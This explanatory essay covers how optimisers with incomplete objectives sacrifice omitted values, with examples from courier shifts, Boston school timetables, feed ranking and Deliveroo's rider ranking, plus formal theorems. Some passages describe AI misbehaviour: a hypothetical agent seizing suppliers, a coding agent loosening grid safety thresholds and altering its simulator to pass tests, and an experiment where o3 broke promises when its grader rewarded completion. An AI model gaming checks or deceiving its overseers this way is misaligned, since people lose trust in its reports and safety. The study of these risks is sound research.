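His example is an AI that makes widgets. It can produce 10 by the conventional method, 15 by an efficient one, 30 with new inventions, 10,000 by dominating the industry, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world and turning everything to widget production. The last option is best if the goal is to make as many widgets as possible. If the goal is exactly 15, the efficient method seems to be enough, and the AI has no obvious reason to disturb anything else.

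Armstrong then showed why a modest target may not be safe either. Suppose the AI loses points according to the square of its distance from 15, and that random events make its output v vary. Its expected score is

−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²,

where E[v] is the average output and var(v), the variance, measures how widely output scatters around that average. The AI can bring the second term to zero by doing its job. To bring the first to zero it has to remove the randomness, and very low variance is itself an unusual value. He suggested that it might build excess capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who could get in its way.

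The argument also applies to the courier's shift. Suppose the platform stops maximising deliveries and asks for exactly 52, which should leave 64 minutes of rest. But on half of all days traffic is bad and a delivery takes 9 minutes. If the program guarantees the 64 minutes, the courier makes 52 deliveries on good days and only 46 on bad ones. The average is 49 and the variance is 9, so the expected loss is 9 + 3² = 18. If the program guarantees only 12 minutes, the courier has 468 minutes available and can make 52 deliveries on both kinds of day, with no loss. The best plan therefore guarantees at most 12 minutes of rest and keeps the other 52 minutes in reserve for traffic. If deliveries took slightly longer still on even a few days a year, the last 12 minutes would go too.

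Armstrong's objection is logically right, since an extreme result depends on both the objective and what the system can change. But his own variance example makes the objection much less reassuring. The example leads to anything like taking control of suppliers only if the system is very powerful. A courier scheduler is not, and can only take the slack out of somebody's day. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have proved general results on the separate question of whether losing an omitted good also leaves people worse off overall.

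### The same pattern in people

Economists described this mechanism in human workers more than twenty years before Russell's remark. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their main model, the burden of effort on the worker depends only on the total attention given to the tasks. Attention plays the same role as the 480 minutes. When the employer pays more for one task, the worker moves attention to it from the others.

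Factory workers on piece rates may produce more items of lower quality. If the employer finds a way to check quality, the workers may mistreat the shared machines instead, so the damage shifts to something else that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss teachers paid by test scores, and they cite a 1989 incident in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the state's tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

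They argued that employers in general, not only those of teachers, may do best to pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist. The harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for a worker's attention, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should be. They also proposed dividing jobs so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure and another gets the rest. The paper is mainly theory, but it fits some observed practice. For example, electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, where parts of the selling job are hard to measure.

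The fixed wage works only for people. A teacher on a flat salary still has reasons to teach well, such as pride or affection for the pupils. If an optimiser's objective gives every plan the same score, the plan it picks depends only on how it breaks ties, and nothing favours a good one. The comparison with people explains the diversion of effort quite well, but this half of the economists' solution does not carry over to optimisers.

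### School start times in Boston

In December 2017 Boston's public schools announced new start times that an optimiser had helped produce. The district was spending over a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport. One bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times, so start times strongly affect how many buses the city needs. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the optimiser, which the three developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their bus-routing program, already in use, had taken 50 buses off the road that autumn and saved almost $5 million without lengthening the average child's ride.

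The model assigns a penalty to each school at each possible start time, and another to each pair of schools at each combination of times. The program multiplies the penalties by weights the district chooses, adds them up and searches for a timetable with a low total. After a public consultation that began in 2016, the district settled on four main goals: more high-school students starting after 8 a.m., fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m., priority for schools with many special-needs students, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve these goals fairly across the city.

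While building the model, the researchers had a small case of an incomplete objective. Calculating the bus routes for every possible timetable would have taken too long, so they used a proxy that rewarded pairs of trips that one bus could make in quick succession. Timetables that scored well on the proxy had too few early and late schools, which increased the number of buses needed. The researchers corrected this by adding a term that rewarded spreading the times out. They could find the error before it affected anyone because they could run the routing program on a finished timetable and count the buses.

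The plan did very well on its own objectives. It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. The researchers estimated that up to $18 million would go back into classrooms. But the plan would also have changed the hours of 84% of the city's 125 public schools, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later.

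Families objected that the plan ignored how they lived. One elementary school was to finish at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10, and a father whose wife also worked told WBUR that his five-year-old could spend 11 hours a day at school. At a public meeting, a single mother said that moving the school's start from 9:30 to 7:15 would mean waking her five-year-old at 5 a.m. and paying for care from 1:15 until 6 p.m. (Dorchester Reporter, 2017). *School committee members call for board to 'revisit' bell times*, from the Boston parents' group QUEST, quotes an estimate that care until 6 p.m. already cost over $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. The objective included the district's transport bill but not families' childcare bills, so a timetable could look cheaper partly because it moved costs from the district to families.

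The objective seems mainly to have left out the size of the change. Without a penalty for change, moving a school by two hours is no worse than moving it by ten minutes, and the program will do either for a small gain elsewhere. All three conditions from the courier example were present. Schools shared the buses, keeping a school at its old time could mean more buses or less sleep for teenagers, and the program was free to move it. A move from 9:30 to 7:15 covers 135 of the 150 minutes between the earliest and latest times the district had surveyed families about.

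Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting change among the objectives they explored with the district, but it is not one of the four main goals. Their method allows any formula for penalising change, and the choice would have mattered. If the penalty rises in proportion to the minutes moved, moving one school by two hours adds the same penalty as moving four schools by half an hour each. If it rises with the square of the minutes, the single large move adds four times the penalty of the four small ones together, which steers the program away from extreme changes.

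The district had also tried to include what families wanted. Parents and staff rated each start time from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the ratings into a citywide preference score. But parents disagreed widely even within the same school, and each extra point on the score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore deliberately stopped optimising the score and relied on the broader goals. However, the survey had asked which times people liked, and a parent with no strong preference between 7:30 and 9:30 may still be unable to switch from one to the other by September.

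One of the most painful complaints concerned special needs, which the objective already included. The Henderson School, where about 42% of the 852 students had special needs, was to open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One father said that his three-year-old daughter, who was fed through a tube overnight and travelled with a nurse, needed almost two hours to get out of the house. In the survey, the Henderson's families had overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8 and 8:30. Officials said at the meeting that earlier buses were more reliable, which they thought would be better for these students. The special-needs goal may have been outweighed by others, such as rest at 0.12, or officials and parents may have disagreed about what would help. Adding a missing term would not have solved either problem.

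The designers, Bertsimas and colleagues, wrote in reply that the families' concerns were legitimate and that the model could include them as further objectives. They also gave their side to Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan. Ito recounts in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that they knew from surveys that some families at every school would be unhappy, but did not expect so much anger. They could have added constraints to rule out outliers such as a 1:30 p.m. finish. They also showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families were white. Ito came to think that the new timetable was better overall than the old one, which had been unfair mostly to poorer families.

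That defence has some merit, but the opposition was broader than the photograph suggests. An essay in The Regulatory Review notes that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil-rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households are less able to adjust to new hours. The essay argues that the researchers could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, though this would have made the plan somewhat less equitable.

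The district dropped the new times on 22 December, 16 days after the School Committee had approved the plan. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) quotes a letter to families in which the superintendent, Tommy Chang, said the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The main goals did not count this disruption. Since the timetable never took effect, nobody knows how bad it would have been. One Henderson mother told WBUR she was looking forward to having her children home earlier and expected other parents to adjust. Keeping the old times also kept what Chang, in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, called their "institutional inequities".

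One of the designers has since emphasised the process more than the formula. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) attributes the failure in Boston to people feeling excluded. When Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian on start times in San Francisco, the two main objectives were reducing transport costs and disruption to families, and officials could explore thousands of timetables. The city adopted new times for 2021, saving over $5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that most of the elementary-school families and staff who answered a survey approved. San Francisco also differed from Boston in that a state law required later starts and schools were reopening after the pandemic, so many families had to rearrange their mornings anyway.

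## When an incomplete objective makes things worse overall

An optimiser can use up something people value and still leave them better off. Boston's new timetable, for example, would have brought large benefits along with the disruption. Leaving something out of the objective does harm overall only when the losses outweigh the gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who gave the earlier example of software that picks posts for a feed, worked out conditions under which the losses from optimising an incomplete objective must eventually exceed the gains. Philosophers and AI researchers were still correcting and extending their result in 2026.

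### The model and its first theorem

In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, each measured by a number. Raising one attribute while the others stay the same always increases the overall value of the state of the world. Raising any attribute uses resources, and total resource use cannot exceed a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The designers' proxy objective includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The optimiser starts from the current state of the world and changes it step by step, within the budget, until the proxy objective reaches its maximum. The model does not specify a search method, so the results hold for any optimiser that reaches that maximum.

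By Theorem 1, if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy objective, which does not include it. The optimiser could then spend the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy objective does include, and get a higher score. But the process ends only when no higher score is available, so this cannot be the final state.

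Russell claimed only that this "often" happens, but Theorem 1 holds without that qualification because all the attributes in the model compete for one budget and the optimiser can change all of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". People may be better off with as little of an omitted attribute as possible if it is worth little compared with what the same resources could otherwise provide.

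### A feed that improves and then gets worse

In the feed example, overall value is the sum of four attributes: revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. The budget represents users' limited attention and screen space, and it caps the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. The best balance is 5 of each, which uses the whole budget (4 × 25 = 100) and gives a total of 20.

The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. By Theorem 1, diversity and well-being fall to their lower bounds. If those bounds are zero, the optimiser splits the budget between revenue and engagement quality. Each reaches √50, or about 7.07, for a total of about 14.1.

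Whether 14.1 is a loss depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a chronological or random feed, which has plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose that diversity and well-being each start at 7, that revenue and quality each start at 1, and that the optimiser shifts the budget evenly from the first pair to the second.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Overall value |
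|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, while overall value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting level. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the proxy score but lowering overall value by 1.86.

The rise and fall come from the squares, which make an attribute harder to raise the higher it already is. At the start, a small cut in diversity allows a gain in revenue seven times as large, but by the third row, a small gain in revenue requires a cut in diversity seven times as large. The optimiser continues because its objective includes revenue but not diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every possible pair of attributes in the objective, and each time people ended up worse off than at the start.

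A company that tested the feed during its first weeks might therefore see both revenue and sound measures of user satisfaction improve, and would have no reason yet to suspect a problem with the objective.

### How bad it can get

In the feed, the damage stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any proxy objective that leaves something out, and any level of overall value, however low, complete optimisation will take overall value down to that level or below it if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

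Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this holds exactly when the problem meets a compactness condition. For every chosen level, the set of states that fit the budget and are at least that good, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. A compact set includes its own edges and does not go on forever in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will therefore eventually exceed the budget or make things worse than the chosen level.

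In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) gives a simple case that fails the condition. The sum of two attributes, x and y, cannot exceed 5, and overall value is x + 2y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. This exchange can therefore continue indefinitely without lowering overall value, and an optimiser that counts only y does no harm.

The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the same exchange as Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states that fit the budget and are at least as good as the chosen level, some state has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound leaves room, slightly lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy objective. The new proxy score is higher than any available at or above the chosen level, so the highest scores must belong to states worse than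 that level.

### Neth's objections

Neth, a philosopher, accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. Suppose that people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, and that overall value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If the objective counts only happiness, beauty falls to zero. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so happiness rises to about 4.25, but overall value falls from 6.64 to 4.25.

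Starting from 3 of each, overall value falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it does not distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one, and Neth concludes that it is too weak. The second case is harmless because beauty cannot fall below 0, which stops the exchange before overall value drops below 4. If beauty could fall to −1, overall value would end at about 3.29, which is lower than at either starting point. If beauty could fall to −10, it would end at about −5.7.

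Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. If no state can be worse than some level m, then every state that fits the budget is at least as good as m, including states with less and less beauty without end. The set of these states is therefore unbounded and not compact. But such a limit does not prevent harm. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The compactness condition is then no longer met, but the optimiser takes the same path, and people who started with 3 of each still end up in a state they consider worse.

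This matters for software that assigns shifts or picks posts. A courier's rest cannot fall below zero, so the prediction of unlimited harm does not apply to shifts. The question for shifts is whether one without rest is worse than the courier's current one.

Neth proposes two conditions that come closer to this. **Minimal Balance** holds if every state with the highest possible overall value has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that the optimiser will miss the best outcome. **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every achievable state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that complete optimisation will leave people worse off than if nobody had switched the optimiser on.

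The courier's shift shows the difference. When r minutes of rest are worth 2√r deliveries, the best plan includes some rest and is worth 68 deliveries, so Minimal Balance holds. An optimiser that counts only deliveries produces a shift worth 60. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the courier's previous shift. Any shift with some rest but less than 256 minutes is worth more than 60, so the optimiser makes it worse. A shift with 320 minutes of rest and 20 deliveries is worth only 55.8, so the optimiser improves it despite removing all the rest.

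Both conditions also require less precise knowledge of people's values than Compactness, which depends on the number someone assigns to each state. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than the present.

Actual Balance arguably comes close to assuming the argument's conclusion, since Theorem 1 establishes that the omitted attribute will go to its minimum and Actual Balance is the assumption that this would be worse than the present. But people can investigate that assumption in a real case by asking whether any gain on the things the system counts would make up for losing the omitted attribute entirely. Neth thinks the answer will often be no, because existing arrangements tend to be at least somewhat balanced and to have reasons behind them. That is plausible for a shift that couriers and managers have adjusted over years,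 but less convincing for Boston's old timetable, which was unfair to poorer families.

Neth also suggests comparing the loss with the burden of avoiding it. In the example of happiness and beauty, the optimiser ends 2.40 below the best state wherever it starts. Finding and maximising people's full values is therefore worthwhile if the burden of measuring and other work is less than 2.40 in the same units.

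All these results describe where an optimiser ends up, not how soon it gets there. They also assume that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that mostly relax that assumption, but Neth doubts these remedies.

Theorem 1 also applies when a designer chooses a measure only because it has correlated with the real goal in the past. For example, if teaching for the test competes with teaching for understanding, maximising test scores reduces understanding to its minimum, and the past correlation between scores and understanding disappears. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that a past correlation does not establish that maximising the measure will maximise the goal. It adds that some proxies never become harmful, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

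### A complete list with the wrong trade-off rates

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that including every attribute people care about in an objective is not enough to prevent harm. They consider objectives that rise with each of these attributes but trade one for another at different rates from the ones people would choose. The courier's shift was such a case when rest had a weight of 0.12, since the plan that scored best still included no rest.

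Their example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant. It buys ingredients on a budget and prepares meals, and its objective includes the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals but leaves customers less satisfied. Once the agent is spending its budget well, it can increase one only by reducing the other. Economists call the combinations where this is true the Pareto frontier.

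Cross and colleagues prove that, if the range of possible states is limited, every point on the frontier is the best point for some objective that includes all the attributes. One such point has the most meals possible and no satisfaction. An agent with the corresponding objective would choose that point, even though the objective rises with satisfaction. Including every attribute does at least ensure that the agent will not choose a state with fewer meals and less satisfaction than another it could have reached.

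The loss from a wrong rate depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the frontier between meals and satisfaction is a quarter circle with a radius of 10, people count satisfaction twice as heavily as meals, and the agent's objective has the weights reversed. The best point is worth 22.4 to people and the agent's choice is worth 17.9, a loss of a fifth. The agent would give up satisfaction entirely on this frontier only if its objective placed almost no value on the first small amount of it, because gaining that amount means giving up hardly any meals. On a straight frontier, such as the one between the courier's deliveries and rest, a much smaller error can lead the agent to give up one of the two entirely.

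Cross and colleagues also consider an objective that agrees with people about most states of the world. At a railway junction with two switches, people most want both trains to go straight, next prefer that only one turns, and least want both to turn, which causes a crash. An agent could rate three of the four settings exactly as people do and still rate the crash highest. The researchers prove that in a world that varies continuously, any limit on how often an objective may disagree with people, short of requiring complete agreement, still allows one that rates the worst state highest. Such an objective can match people's values everywhere except at the worst state and states very close to it.

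They acknowledge that these proofs show only that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the objective with the spike "not particularly natural". Estimating the likelihood would require knowing which objectives a training process tends to produce, and the model contains no information about that. The restaurant result is more worrying in practice, because designers routinely choose weights by hand and a wrong weight requires no strange coincidence.

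### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could also try to make the objective safe by supplying far more information about what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much would be needed. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about. Such an objective lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it puts no limit on the agent's methods.

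They compare a humanoid robot that acts at random with a highly capable robot that maximises a random objective. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second will rearrange the world to suit its objective, which is likely to be disastrous. They therefore attribute the danger to competence, and they define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between these two outcomes.

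Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain about people's values:

bits needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has of achieving any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the required standard is above the result of maximising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p accounts for the need for backup plans. If each safe outcome is achievable only one time in a million, the designer has to identify about a million of them before the agent can expect to achieve one.

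The minimum then depends on how large D is. If the required standard is 0.5 on their scale and an arbitrary objective achieves 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a tiny fraction of the data AI companies train on. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they suppose that specifying a single safe outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes. This amounts to assuming that safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

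The theorem also assumes that people's verdict on one outcome contains no information about their verdict on any other. In reality, anyone who learns that people dislike a blackout in Leeds can infer that they would dislike one in York. Marklund and colleagues partly address this by grouping similar outcomes that people judge identically. They argue that the number of backup plans may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. But they still treat the groups as independent of each other, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem therefore describes conditions under which a safe objective would be impossible to write, but leaves open whether the real world meets them.

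In one illustration, a utility company has a coding agent maintain the software for a power grid, and rewards it for reducing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds so that there are fewer shutdowns, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could fix either problem once it knew about it, but it could not list every such problem in advance. Its objective is therefore incomplete in the same way as what economists call an incomplete contract, and the agent searches for the gaps.

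Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable agent can improve on the starting point even if its objective contains very little information. The feed is similar, since people do best if the optimiser stops halfway.

They acknowledge that their model differs from current practice. Companies often train an AI system for a limited period, then freeze its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before deploying it. Such a system is not explicitly maximising anything while people use it.

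### Whether the argument describes trained networks

Some AI researchers go further and argue that this reasoning misdescribes deep learning, the method behind most current AI. In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor quotes a version of Russell's remark and calls it largely false for deep learning, because the systems' parameters mostly do not grow to extreme values.

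That is true of the parameters, but Russell's variables are features of the world, such as minutes of rest or a school's opening time. A network with moderate parameters can still produce a timetable with no rest.

A better objection is that training a system on a measure does not necessarily produce a system that pursues the measure. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, to predict text as accurately as possible, but the model does not try to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* develops the point for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. Turner argues that rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away. The robot need not pursue the reward itself. If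 it does not, it is not searching for the state of the world with the highest reward, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

This objection does not affect the systems in the earlier examples. The courier scheduler and the Boston timetable program searched directly among possible plans for one that scored well, which is what the theorems describe. Some trained systems search too. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion describes an agent that uses one network to predict the results of its actions and another to estimate how good those results are, then searches for the plan with the highest estimate. If the second network overrates some bad outcomes, the search will tend to find them. A critic replies that an agent able to reflect on its own planning would have no reason to use the search in that way. People sometimes avoid plans that look suspiciously good, but to do the same, an agent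 would need some source of suspicion besides the estimate it is maximising.

People also disagree about systems without an explicit search. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion of Turner's thesis, includes a reply that the thesis fails even for policy-gradient training, a common method that makes a model's better-scoring outputs more likely. The reason given is meta-learning, in which training produces a network that runs its own learning procedure. That procedure may optimise for reward even though policy-gradient training only strengthens habits.

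Errors in a reward affect what a model learns even when the model does not pursue the reward, and they sometimes help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training in which one output is mediocre, another is excellent, and the model initially produces the mediocre one more often. Because the mediocre output is still better than the model's average, training makes it more likely, which can delay the move to the excellent one. A proxy reward that wrongly scores the mediocre output as bad prevents this delay, so true quality rises faster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such benefit because only the final state matters in it, not the route.

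*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the best recent evidence on whether models come to pursue their reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

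| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less on what its developers wanted. A model like this could easily sacrifice a consideration that the grader leaves out, just as rest could be sacrificed in the courier's shift.

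The result is evidence against the claim that trained models never pursue their reward, but it does not show that they generally do. Højmark and colleagues tested models on coding tasks, limit their conclusions to the situations they tested, and accept that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. An engineer can read a shift scheduler's objective in its code and see that the program maximises it, but researchers have to find out by experiment what a trained model pursues, if anything, and the answer can change during training.

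## Shift allocation, ratings and pace: omission in the management of workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. People usually write the software's scores and objectives by hand, but employers rarely publish them, so workers have to infer from their own shifts and pay what the software counts. A partial exception is the system that the food-delivery company Deliveroo used to ration shifts in Italy, which a judge described at length after trade unions challenged it in court.

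### How Deliveroo rationed shifts

Until November 2020, Deliveroo riders in Italy could get work by booking sessions for the following week, or by logging in without a booking if their zone had a free session at that moment. Three local branches of CGIL, Italy's largest trade union, sued over the booking system in December 2019. These details come from the order that Bologna's labour court (Tribunale di Bologna, 2020) issued on 31 December 2020.

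Booking opened every Monday at 11 a.m. for the 15% of riders with the best statistics, at 3 p.m. for the next 25% and at 5 p.m. for the remaining 60%. Later groups could choose only from the sessions that earlier groups had left.

Two figures determined a rider's group. "Reliability" fell when a rider missed a booked session. "Participation" counted how often a rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, when demand was highest.

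To count as taking part, a rider had to log in within the first 15 minutes of the session, and the app accepted log-ins only from inside the booked zone. A rider who logged in after 20 minutes could still make deliveries, but the session counted as missed. The statistics covered 14 days of work. The day of a cancelled session counted as one of the 14 only if the rider had given less than 24 hours' notice.

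Deliveroo told the court that riders could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting their statistics. But it warned on its website that a late cancellation might lower them, and its witness, Martino Madelli, eventually accepted that it could do so through the participation figure. The court concluded that late cancellation could count against a rider, but it could not check the calculation because Deliveroo never disclosed the formula.

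Many accounts, including Clifford Chance's *The Italian courts lead the way on explainable AI* (2021), call the ranking algorithm "Frank". Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a different program that assigned orders to riders and had nothing to do with their statistics. The ruling concerns the booking system.

### One missed evening

Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. In his experience, a rider could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two, sometimes none, in the third. One July, he said, cancelling weekend sessions late had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third.

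One more absence may be enough to cause a fall of that size. If reliability were simply the share of booked sessions that a rider attended, a rider who attended 18 of the 21 sessions in the window would have a reliability of about 86%, and one who attended 17 would have about 81%.

Suppose this rider is in the second group and falls ill on a Saturday with a session booked for 8 p.m. Cancelling would make the day count as one with no peak session worked. If the rider stayed in bed without cancelling, the session would be recorded as missed at 8:15. The rider could protect both figures only by travelling to the zone, logging in and turning down every order. Deliveroo offered this option in its defence, and the court answered that someone who is ill, or looking after a sick child, normally cannot leave home.

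If the rider stays in bed and drops to the third group, they will find one or two hours of work to book the next Monday instead of 13 to 17, a loss of 11 to 16 hours a week. Deliveroo's website described the window as 14 days worked, not 14 calendar days, so a rider who now works only one or two days a week would need 7 to 14 weeks to push the missed Saturday out of it. Even at two days a week and the smallest weekly loss, the rider would lose 77 hours of bookings because of one evening's illness.

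That estimate is rough because older absences would also drop out of the window, work without a booking might add days to it, and Prisco's hours may not have been typical. But the system made recovery difficult, since a rider needed sessions to improve the statistics that determined who got them.

A rider who expected to be ill could cancel a day ahead without penalty, but if strikers did the same, Deliveroo could give their sessions to others and the strike would have no effect. How far striking lowered a rider's ranking depended on how many people joined, because the groups were percentages of riders. If all riders stayed away on the same evening, everyone's reliability would fall and their order might hardly change, but if only one in ten did, those riders would fall behind the rest. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected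 to lose future work as well as the day's pay.

Neither illness nor strikes appeared in the two figures. Both still had a negative indirect weight, in the sense used earlier for point scores, because they make people miss sessions, which lowers the score.

### The two absences that Deliveroo excused

Deliveroo excused absences when an accident demonstrably prevented a rider from working consecutive shifts or when a technical failure took the site down. In these cases, the company ran a program that simulated attendance or removed the damage, so riders kept their previous statistics. Madelli said that internal procedures allowed no other exceptions.

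This evidence badly weakened Deliveroo's defence. The company had argued that its riders were self-employed and that their reasons for missing a session were therefore irrelevant. It described the software as unaware of those reasons, and the unions called it blind. The Tribunale di Bologna held that the two exceptions proved the company could take reasons into account, and that ignoring all the others was a conscious choice. Checking a sick note takes some effort, but the company already checked evidence of accidents. It therefore left the other reasons out deliberately, and difficulty of measurement explains little of the omission.

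The court found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo's system treated riders who were on strike, ill or caring for a sick child the same as riders who skipped a session for a trivial reason. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 in damages, publish the decision on its website and pay for an extract in a national newspaper. It did not order a change to the software, because Deliveroo had stopped using the statistics to control booking on 2 November 2020, eight weeks before the ruling.

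Deliveroo rejected the decision. *Italy*, a bulletin from the International Organisation of Employers, quotes Matteo Sarzana, general manager of Deliveroo Italy, as saying that "not a single case of objective and real discrimination emerged" at the trial. Sarzana added that the ruling rested on a hypothetical assessment of a system no longer in use.

Sarzana had a point about the evidence, since the unions did not identify a rider who had lost particular sessions because of a strike. Prisco came closest, but the order does not give his reason for cancelling. But the law did not require a named victim. Once the unions had given the court grounds to presume discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo’s algorithm*, observes that the company lost partly because it did not explain how the system worked. The ruling is good evidence of how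 the system treated absences and how riders could lose work as a result, but it contains no estimate of how many riders lost work or how much they lost.

Like Deliveroo, the delivery company Foodinho ranked its riders. Its "excellence" score counted regular attendance, work in busy periods and failures to show up. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) found discrimination in this case too.

The booking system had advantages for some riders. Those in the top group could fill a working week in advance, and penalties for missed sessions encouraged people to release bookings that others could use. The Bologna court objected to the lack of any way to justify an absence, even with proof of a legally protected reason, but not to the incentive itself. Riders' contracts also let them refuse any order while logged in. In Vice's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used ‘Discriminatory’ Algorithm*, a spokesperson says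 that over 80% of riders in Deliveroo's latest survey valued flexibility above all else. Nothing in the case contradicts the company's figure, but riders who value flexibility can still object to losing shifts after an illness.

### Shop schedules, sleep and childcare

Shops often schedule staff to match the expected number of customers and minimise paid idle time. If the scheduling objective counts only labour costs and sales, it leaves out employees' sleep, childcare and second jobs, and an hour of work counts the same whether the employee learned of it a month ago or last night.

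The best evidence on these effects comes from an experiment at Gap, the American clothing retailer. In *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019) first surveyed the staff. Employees slept an average of 6.2 hours on days they worked and 7.9 on days off, and 47% said their schedule interfered with getting enough sleep. Almost a quarter of parents said their schedule had disrupted their childcare in the past month. Over three months, 56% of fathers and 39% of mothers had cancelled something important to their child because of work.

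These figures describe people with unstable schedules but do not show what the schedules caused. The same employees also had serious money problems. About half reported at least moderate food insecurity, such as skipping meals or being unable to afford balanced ones, and nearly half had another job. Their poor sleep, for example, may be partly due to worry about paying the rent.

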